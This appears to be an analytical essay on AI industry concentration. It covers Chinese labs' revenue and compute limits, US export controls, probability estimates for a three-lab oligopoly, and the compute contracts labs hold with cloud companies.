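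The length of the lag determines whether this works. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $1 billion to train earns $3 billion a year after running costs, or $250 million a month. If an imitation took all of that revenue as soon as it appeared, the lab would need a four-month lead to recover the cost of training. A two-month lead would recover only half of it, while a seven-month lead would leave a profit of $750 million. Some measured lags are shorter than four months and others are longer. Real imitations take only part of the leader's revenue, so a shorter lead can be enough, but the leader also has to pay for research that never reaches a product.

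Followers also need a reason to keep releasing their weights. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has changed its policy on this more than once. Cloud companies have a stronger motive, because they can give a model away and charge for the computers that run it. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, 175 days behind the closed frontier. Ergo is now the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure.

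## Judging whether a Chinese lab could be one of the three

Many of the strongest followers are Chinese. They can hold prices down even when they are a few months behind the leaders, but a mixed triopoly would require one of them to win a large share of worldwide sales. That lab would need a good enough model, chips to run it on, and customers outside China who pay the lab.

### The leading Chinese developers

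Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six notable developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The table shows their annualised AI revenue as of September 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI's October report on how Chinese AI companies make money, as summarised by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

| Developer | Main models | Revenue ($ billion a year) | Share of the six |
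|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | 4.0 | 36% |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 2.4 | 22% |
| Z.ai | GLM | 1.8 | 16% |
| Moonshot | Kimi | 1.0 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 1.0 | 9% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, Hailuo (video) | 0.8 | 7% |

Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at the time and OpenAI about $40 billion. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover selling access to models, so they leave out some of those companies' AI income.

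Moonshot has the strongest claim to being China's most capable lab. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index that month. Moonshot chose to publish results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

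K3, however, scored only 32.2% overall on British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's October successor matched a model Anthropic had released in June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. That is a lag of about four months on the kind of long task where open models had looked weakest.

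Over a longer period the gap has been larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But to rank third, a Chinese lab only has to beat the third-best American lab, as Moonshot did in July while Google was struggling.

### Export controls as they now stand

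The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened one part of the rules in January 2026 and tightened others in May and November.

The January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. BIS now decides case by case whether to license their export to China, where it used to presume refusal. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so each one adds one H100e. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so China can get at most a third of the H200s sold in the two markets. The cap has little room to grow because American labs have moved on to faster chips.

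In May BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for American chips wherever it takes delivery of them (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). A Chinese lab could still rent American chips that someone else owned in a country such as Malaysia.

The November rule restricts this too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

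12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times that size. A Chinese lab renting less than the threshold could run experiments but couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

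How much this hurts Chinese labs depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can trace a customer's ultimate owner. Z.ai is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations.

### Large linked systems and Huawei's output

A large model has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as their number. A standard H200 server links eight chips, which have 1.1 terabytes of fast memory between them. If Moonshot stores each of K3's parameters in four bits, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least two servers, joined by a network slower than the links inside each server. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which link 72 chips, has enough memory for nine copies of the model, but American rules keep those racks out of China.

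Engineers can work around slow links, as they did with K3, but the performance penalty grows with model size. A model with 20 trillion parameters would fit in a single GB200 rack but need nine H200 servers.

China's main alternative is Huawei, whose CloudMatrix system links 384 of its own chips, but Huawei struggles to make enough of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for tighter controls, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in processing performance. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from such controls, but it gives specific reasons for Huawei's low output. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

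Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027, Huawei's share would halve even if its own output grew by a quarter. According to Epoch AI, Chinese labs' job advertisements suggest that the labs still rely on Nvidia while they try out domestic chips.

### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned chips equivalent to about a million H100s. A single lab with all of them would have had only about as much compute as Meta's lab, and they were shared among several cloud companies and labs. To produce a global leader, China would probably have to concentrate its chips in one or two labs, leaving fewer for the others.

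Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, surveyed 13 companies and projected that they would invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It estimated American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, nearly six times the 13 companies' total.

The compute gap may be wider than the spending gap. Anthropic cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This ratio and the spending ratio would be consistent if a dollar bought roughly half as much compute in China, though they may not cover the same period.

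### Funding

Money also limits China's chip purchases. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American cloud companies' cash flow fell steeply too, but they raised $163 billion of debt in the same six months. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares.

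Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), an account of the Rhodium study. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $27 billion on compute in about eight months.

The Chinese labs' valuations also leave them exposed to a fall in share prices. Moonshot was worth about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek 163 times, while Anthropic was worth 21 times. If investors lose interest, the state may not replace their money. State funds provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but Rhodium expects further state money to go mainly to chips.

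### Why popular models earn so little

Chinese labs have many users, but few of them pay. According to 张's account of the Epoch AI report, Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app about 170 million and DeepSeek about 130 million. At MiniMax, the only company with detailed figures, about 6% of app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. OpenAI has a similarly low share of paying users but charges them more.

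A lab that releases a model's weights has a harder time selling access to that model through an API. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, the same day it put the model on the OpenRouter marketplace. Twelve other companies were selling the model within a day, and 26 were by 15 September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in those 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's traffic fell by 70%. By the report's estimate, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

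Custom systems for government agencies, state companies and banks are more profitable. They brought Z.ai 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%. But each system needs its own installation and maintenance, so costs rise with sales. Z.ai has cut back on these systems, and their share of revenue fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

Moonshot is trying to charge for its open weights. Under its K3 licence, companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must negotiate a commercial agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the licence, because it isn't settled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

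The last source of income is indirect. Alibaba and ByteDance can use free models to bring customers to their cloud services and advertising, which MiniMax and Moonshot can't do at a similar scale.

### A separate group behind China's own clouds

Rhodium counts Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as China's hyperscalers. Huawei and the three state telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) also invest heavily in AI infrastructure, and ByteDance sells cloud services through its Volcano Engine division. Smaller firms such as GDS and VNET run data centres independently. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* reports that Chinese AI companies earn mainly from cloud platforms, project contracts and the use of computing power, whereas their overseas rivals depend on subscriptions and API fees.

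Chinese labs have their home market largely to themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. The number of Chinese labs could still fall, because independent labs rent chips from cloud companies that also develop models. If chips remain scarce, Alibaba or ByteDance can supply its own lab first and sell model access below cost, making up the difference on cloud services. A lab such as MiniMax would then pay more for compute and earn less from its models.

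The six companies have an HHI of about 2,280 based on the revenue in the table, the same concentration as a market of 4.4 equally sized firms, and the top three take 75% of the total. These figures are rough because some of the revenue comes from abroad and the table leaves out Tencent and Baidu.

China's market isn't narrowing yet, though. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun developing their own language models, and compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing so in the United States. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August 2026, so independent labs can still grow quickly.

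### Chinese models on American clouds

Because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, American companies can use them by paying an American host, without buying anything from China. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas, so American infrastructure lets its models reach more users than they otherwise could.

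Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The article also reported that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

These details come from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Their November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. It also found that no American open-weight model could compete at the same price and performance. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days later, is an attempt to provide such a model, but it is further behind the frontier than Moonshot's best model.

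The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts a model itself can keep running it if the developer raises prices or stops releasing new versions, and can replace it without removing any equipment. But the chairs are right that modified models are hard to trace, and replacing one can take months of work.

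This trade means the United States and China are not entirely separate markets. American models are mostly absent from China, but Chinese models compete for routine work in the United States and may already affect American labs' prices. Kan and colleagues thought Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was about as good as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and suspected that Meta had deliberately priced it just below GLM-5.2.

American clouds that host Kimi solve Moonshot's shortage of chips for serving foreign customers, but they would keep most of the income. With a 30% share of their sales, Moonshot would match Gemini's $12 billion a year only if the clouds sold $40 billion of Kimi a year, as much as OpenAI's entire revenue.

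Either the American or the Chinese government could restrict trade in Chinese models. The House chairs want Congress to support American alternatives and set lasting rules on Chinese models, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. But limits on access to American models could push buyers in other countries towards Chinese labs.

### Whether compute decides the contest

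In a paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs, and American labs could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese labs catch up or even move ahead. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute should widen over time because labs use compute to train bigger models, run experiments that lead to better algorithms, and operate the AI systems that increasingly carry out research.

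On 9 July, SemiAnalysis similarly judged that the Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. Moonshot announced K3 a week later. K3 was still behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, so SemiAnalysis could still be right, but a shortage of compute clearly hadn't kept a Chinese lab out of the top three.

The length of the lag is harder to explain by compute. Anthropic says the compute gap appears to be widening, yet recent measurements put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind, no worse than the average since 2023. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs renting or smuggling chips and copying American models. If so, the lag should lengthen in 2027 as the November rule takes effect. If it stays at three to seven months even though BIS grants few licences, the case for compute as the deciding factor will look much weaker.

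Anthropic has also shifted its emphasis. The May paper attributed most past gains in AI capability to using more compute, whereas Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. The two statements are compatible if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, but other labs can copy an algorithm, unlike a data centre.

Others expect price and adoption to matter more than having the best model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI. Using the models produces real-world data that American labs can't easily obtain, even with better models. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that faster adoption could outweigh having slightly less intelligent models.

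The adoption argument is plausible for robotics, where data from physical work is scarce, but it doesn't explain how a Chinese lab would become one of three dominant sellers of general-purpose models, because the gains go mostly to the manufacturers. DeepSeek is better evidence that efficiency can be profitable. Its V4 models earn an estimated gross margin of 70% to 80% on API sales despite low prices, but its revenue is about a sixty-fifth of Anthropic's.

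### Which triopoly fits the evidence

The Chinese lab Moonshot briefly ranked third in model ability in July 2026, but no Chinese lab is close to the top three in sales. ByteDance, the largest Chinese seller, earns about a third as much from models as Google did from Gemini in the second quarter. Most Chinese labs would also struggle to get enough chips to serve a much larger foreign business themselves.

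An American triopoly is a better description of revenue outside China, though the third lab is much weaker than the first two. The description's main flaw is that it leaves out Chinese labs, which the leaders can't ignore when they set prices for routine work.

Two national oligopolies fit the evidence best, because law and company policy keep most spending on models with domestic labs in both countries. The Chinese group is closer to six labs than three, and Chinese labs can release their weights abroad but collect little of the money those weights earn there. A top three with both American and Chinese labs would become more likely if Microsoft, Amazon and Google agreed to pay Moonshot its 30%, since a Chinese lab could then grow abroad without owning or renting the chips.

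## Estimating the probability that three labs dominate

The claim that three labs will dominate can't yet be scored as a forecast because it doesn't specify a date, a measure of dominance or a cut-off. Amodei's figure of "three, maybe four" players, from his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, has the same problem. The choice of measure matters more than almost anything else.

### From a claim to a question

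One possible question is whether exactly three labs will be within six months of the best model on 31 December 2028. To check, a judge would look up the best score that any publicly available model had reached by 30 June 2028, then count the labs with a model that matches or beats it. Another is whether the three labs with the most revenue will earn at least 80% of the world's revenue from AI models in 2028.

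In late 2026 these two questions had opposite answers. At least five labs passed the six-month test at the start of December. Anthropic and OpenAI were in front, and Google's November model had beaten the best score of three weeks earlier. Moonshot was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Amazon would fall more than six months behind around 9 December unless it released a better model. A three-month limit would have excluded Amazon and, narrowly, Moonshot.

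Revenue was far more concentrated. In September Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, OpenAI $40 billion and the six Chinese developers $11 billion together. Gemini was running at about $12 billion in the second quarter. On these figures, the top three had

(65 + 40 + 12) ÷ 128 = 91%

of the total. Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral and others are missing from it, but they would need more than $18 billion between them to bring the share below 80%.

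However, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had 82%, so a market dominated by only two labs can also pass the 80% test. A better question would also require the third lab to hold at least 10%. Google, with about 9%, would have narrowly missed that threshold.

The wording also has to define revenue. *The Warring States Period* cites an estimate that total AI revenue was running at $175 billion a year in July. The same three labs had only 67% of that broader total.

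Smaller details can change the answer too. The capability question should name the version of the benchmark and exclude unreleased models. It should also say whether Amazon and Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, count as one lab or two. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a carefully worded question called *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* It names five American labs, requires one company to acquire another, and rules out partnerships and minority stakes. Traders put the chance at 9% in December 2025, but very few had taken part.

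### What existing forecasts measure

*How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) is a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its members. In early November 2025, the estimate from 67 forecasters was six. This was a forecast made about two months before the deadline, not the final count.

The contenders people had in mind in 2023 included today's three leaders by revenue but missed some labs that later came near the frontier. A related question, copied to Manifold, listed the frontier labs of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It also listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as labs that would join them if they had about ten times as much training compute. Moonshot and xAI, both founded that year, were on neither list. A forecast based only on today's contenders could miss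 newcomers in the same way.

Newcomers are the subject of Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), which counts labs that reach the front within two years of their founding. Expectations have fallen:

| New leading labs before 2030 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 or 3 | 45% | 33% |
| 4 or 5 | 12% | 12% |

The number of forecasters rose from 33 to 41 between the two dates, so part of the change may come from who answered. The question also excludes labs that leave the frontier or take longer than two years to reach it.

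Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up founded in 2024, is now one of the slower challengers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, rates it the most credible challenger in terms of resources. SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, and that deal should increase its compute about tenfold. Even so, FutureSearch's median date for SSI reaching the frontier is April 2031, with some chance that it gets there as early as November 2027.

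None of the AI questions that Metaculus featured in June 2026 was about whether three labs would dominate. A related question was whether the top two labs' combined revenue would exceed $1 trillion a year in 2030, and nine forecasters put the chance at 70%. Their combined revenue was running at about $105 billion a year in September 2026, so it would have to grow nearly tenfold. Even that growth would not show what share of the market they held.

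A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, comes closest to asking whether three labs will dominate. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from April to June 2026. Respondents used a slider to estimate how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, from 0 (two or three) to 100 (dozens). On that scale, 46% answered on the side nearer two or three and 54% on the side nearer dozens.

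The 46% is the share of respondents who expected concentration, not the probability of two or three labs. Anyone who set the slider at 40 counts as expecting concentration, even if they had ten actors in mind. The experts disagree sharply, with answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale and only a tenth between 40 and 60. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. Of those who gave their field, 28% worked in international relations or security studies, the largest group, and 17% in AI or computer science research.

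Some analysts expect fewer than three labs to dominate. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He expected them to take about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and 40% to 50% of that added in 2027, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

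Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the two labs took 30% of the 2026 additions and 45% of the 2027 additions, they would get 31.5 of the first 80 gigawatts. To hold more than half of the 150 gigawatts added over all three years, they would have to raise their share again, to about 62% of the 2028 additions. Newer chips do more per watt, which lowers the required share a little, while capacity from before 2026 raises it. Patel also named things that could stop the two labs, including higher compute prices and safety rules that keep their best models off the market. A third lab might also remain close in ability with much less compute, as Moonshot has.

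### A survival calculation

Without a direct forecast, an analyst can estimate each lab's chance of staying at the frontier and combine the results. As a hypothetical example, suppose six labs, A to F, have chances of 90%, 90%, 80%, 50%, 40% and 40%. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so one lab's failure doesn't change the others' chances.

The probability that A, B and C remain while D, E and F drop out is then

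0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 11.7%

There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. Adding their probabilities gives a 26% chance that exactly three survive, and more than half of that comes from trios other than the obvious one. The chance that three or fewer survive is 34%. The most likely result is four survivors, at 37%.

The answer moves moderately when one estimate changes.

| Change | Exactly three | Three or fewer |
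|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 34% |
| Lab D falls from 50% to 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Lab D rises from 50% to 80% | 18% | 23% |
| Lab C falls from 80% to 50% | 31% | 46% |

Being badly wrong about one lab therefore does not change the answer much. Adding a 10% chance that a seventh lab joins the frontier would lower the probability of exactly three only from 26% to 24%.

### When several labs fail together

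The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the labs' outcomes are independent. Labs share many investors, rent from the same cloud companies and depend on the same belief that AI will pay for itself. If that belief collapsed, several labs could lose their funding in the same month.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a crisis. In a crisis, the six labs' chances of staying at the frontier are 75%, 75%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Without one, they are 95%, 95%, 90%, 60%, 50% and 50%. Each lab's overall chance is the same as before. Lab D, for example, has 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. But the number of survivors is much less predictable:

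| Labs remaining | Independent | In a crisis | No crisis | Crisis risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 8% | 54% | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 26% | 34% | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 37% | 11% | 36% | 29% |
| 5 or 6 | 28% | 1% | 47% | 36% |

The chance of three or fewer labs rises only from 34% to 35%. The chance of exactly three drops to 19%, and the chance of two or fewer nearly doubles. A shared risk makes both very good and very bad outcomes more common, so outcomes in between, such as exactly three labs, become less likely.

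A crisis would hurt some labs more than others. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue, while Moonshot and SSI need investors. Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dylan Patel, so it is less exposed than it was a year earlier. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those in the railway industry, unless regulators act first. A lab could then stop competing while its models and staff continued under another name.

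When one lab drops out, however, its customers, researchers and rented chips become available to the rest, and the Cournot model implies that each survivor earns more. This makes a collapse to one or two labs less likely than the crisis example suggests, but we don't know by how much, since no frontier lab of this size has yet failed.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

Each lab's chances also depend on what kind of market AI becomes. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possibilities, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, wrote them to help European governments plan for several futures instead of one.

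| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who makes the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many companies, as with medicines whose patents have expired |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large producers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Different leaders in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | A few companies with the capital of a hyperscaler |

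Two of the four scenarios therefore leave only a few producers. In Big AI, each new generation of models needs more compute, data and money than the last, and buyers can't easily substitute one lab's model for another's. Gahntz considers this the only scenario that would justify the leading labs' valuations, because they could collect oligopoly profits. In Brent Crude AI, the labs sell nearly the same thing, much as oil companies do, and most of the value goes to whoever owns the infrastructure. Three labs could pass both the capability and revenue tests in that scenario without having much power over prices, unless a chip shortage limited how much each could sell.

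Specialized Frontiers would make the question harder to settle. Three labs might lead in law and another three in drug design, each group relying on data that outsiders can't get. A worldwide count would show many labs, but a hospital or law firm might still have only three to choose from.

The two axes of the scenarios affect each other, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If models become interchangeable, margins shrink and fewer labs can recover a large investment, so Brent Crude AI could end with even fewer producers than Big AI. The market now has features of both scenarios, since models are interchangeable for routine work but not for the hardest jobs.

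### What should change the estimate

The top three labs already hold more than 80% of model developers' revenue, so the chance that they still will at the end of 2028 is well above one half. The chance that exactly three labs will be within six months of the best model is well below one half, because at least two of the present five would have to fall behind without any other lab replacing them.

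| Event | Exactly three within six months | Top three hold 80% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A lab near the frontier stops training its own models or sells itself to a rival | More likely | More likely |
| The labs ranked fourth to sixth fall further behind over several releases | More likely | More likely |
| The leader's margin keeps growing on an unchanged benchmark | More likely at first, less likely once the second or third lab drops out | More likely |
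| A funding crisis begins | More likely, though two or fewer also becomes much more likely | More likely |
| SSI or another newcomer releases a competitive model | Less likely | Little change at first |
| More open-weight labs come within six months | Less likely | Less likely only if the leaders lose sales or cut prices |
| Cloud companies start paying Moonshot for sales of Kimi | Little change | Less likely |

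Brandt and Segal also asked the experts they surveyed about political events. More than 60% thought that the nationalisation of a frontier lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and 53% thought the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% expected a major open-source release to spread that ability. Nationalisation has the least certain effect, because a government that took over one lab and left the others alone wouldn't change the number of labs, but one that closed the others could reduce it to one.

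AI that speeds up AI research could have the largest effect. *The Warring States Period* predicts that money and talent will gather around the first lab to show convincing evidence of it, and that leadership will otherwise keep changing hands. Its author predicted a year earlier that the cost of AI would concentrate returns in a handful of companies, but admits underestimating how willing investors were to fund challengers. Faster research would also change what the six-month limit means. If progress doubled in speed, a lab six months behind would still count, even though it would be twice as far behind in ability.

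## Reading the contracts between labs and cloud companies

A lab's chance of staying among the leaders depends partly on the compute it has already ordered. By mid-November 2026, AI companies had signed $1.57 trillion of contracts for computing power, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI's contracts came to $730.4 billion, about 18 times its annualized revenue in September, and Anthropic's came to $671.5 billion, about 10 times its own. These totals include both money the labs must pay and money they may never spend, depending on the terms of each contract.

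### Terms to look for

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Minimum payment, or "take or pay" | The lab pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it uses less, so it bears the risk of weak demand |
| Exclusivity | The lab must buy compute from one cloud company, or sell its models only through that company |
| Revenue share | One company pays the other a percentage of its sales |
| Equity stake | The cloud company owns part of the lab and gains if the lab's value rises, with or without votes |
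| Cloud credits | An investor pays partly in computing time, which the lab can use only on that investor's cloud |
| Chip choice | The lab adapts its software to a cloud company's own chips, which makes moving elsewhere slower |
| Right to take capacity back, or "clawback" | The cloud company can reclaim its chips for its own use or for another customer |

These terms can reinforce one another. A lab that owes Amazon a large minimum payment and has tuned its software for Amazon's chips has little reason to leave, even if its contract allows it to use other clouds.

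### What the FTC staff found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the first official account of these contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The order was part of a market study, not an accusation of wrongdoing, as kube-dojo's online history *The Monopoly* explains. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

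The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity in the labs and some rights to revenue sharing, exclusivity, consultation and control. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, and the partners shared technical and business information. The staff warned that these partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it expensive for a lab to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

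The exclusivity terms have changed most since then. The cloud companies still hold equity and collect revenue shares, but the labs have now promised them far more money than the cloud companies have invested.

### OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its only cloud provider. It later invested much more, reportedly paying partly in cloud credits. The companies then loosened their agreement in stages.

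| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft was the preferred partner |
| January 2025 | Other suppliers too, but Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | API on Microsoft's Azure cloud only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier, after OpenAI committed $250 billion to Azure | API still on Azure only, but some joint products with other companies |
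| April 2026 | Any supplier, with Microsoft as the primary one | Any cloud, with new products going to Azure first |

In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that tested Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights. Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but didn't sue. In a joint statement that month, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests. The April agreement ended that restriction by letting OpenAI sell everything on any cloud.

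*The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) sets out the April terms. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and technology until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights to them. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20%. The cap makes OpenAI's payments more like a debt, since each one reduces what it still owes.

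The April agreement also removed a possible source of conflict. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people), and the companies could have disagreed about when that had happened. Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress.

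OpenAI has spread its spending across other suppliers, and the largest of these deals is with Oracle, for about $300 billion. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs. If Anthropic accounts for its $110 billion minimum, OpenAI accounts for about $138 billion. OpenAI also agreed in summer 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the cancellation terms for most of this spending, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $730.4 billion it could avoid.

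### What Anthropic must pay

Anthropic's obligations are much clearer because it has filed an S-1, the registration statement that US companies publish before selling shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms. The table combines these terms with the amended minimums reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

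| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | To July 2033 | Anthropic must make up any shortfall, with some exceptions |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | To April 2036 | Anthropic must make up any shortfall, with some exceptions |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel parts that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Depends on delivery, price and other conditions |
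| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic can end the first three agreements completely only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, so Anthropic would still be bound if demand for Claude fell. Its customers have made no comparable commitment, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and can leave at any time.

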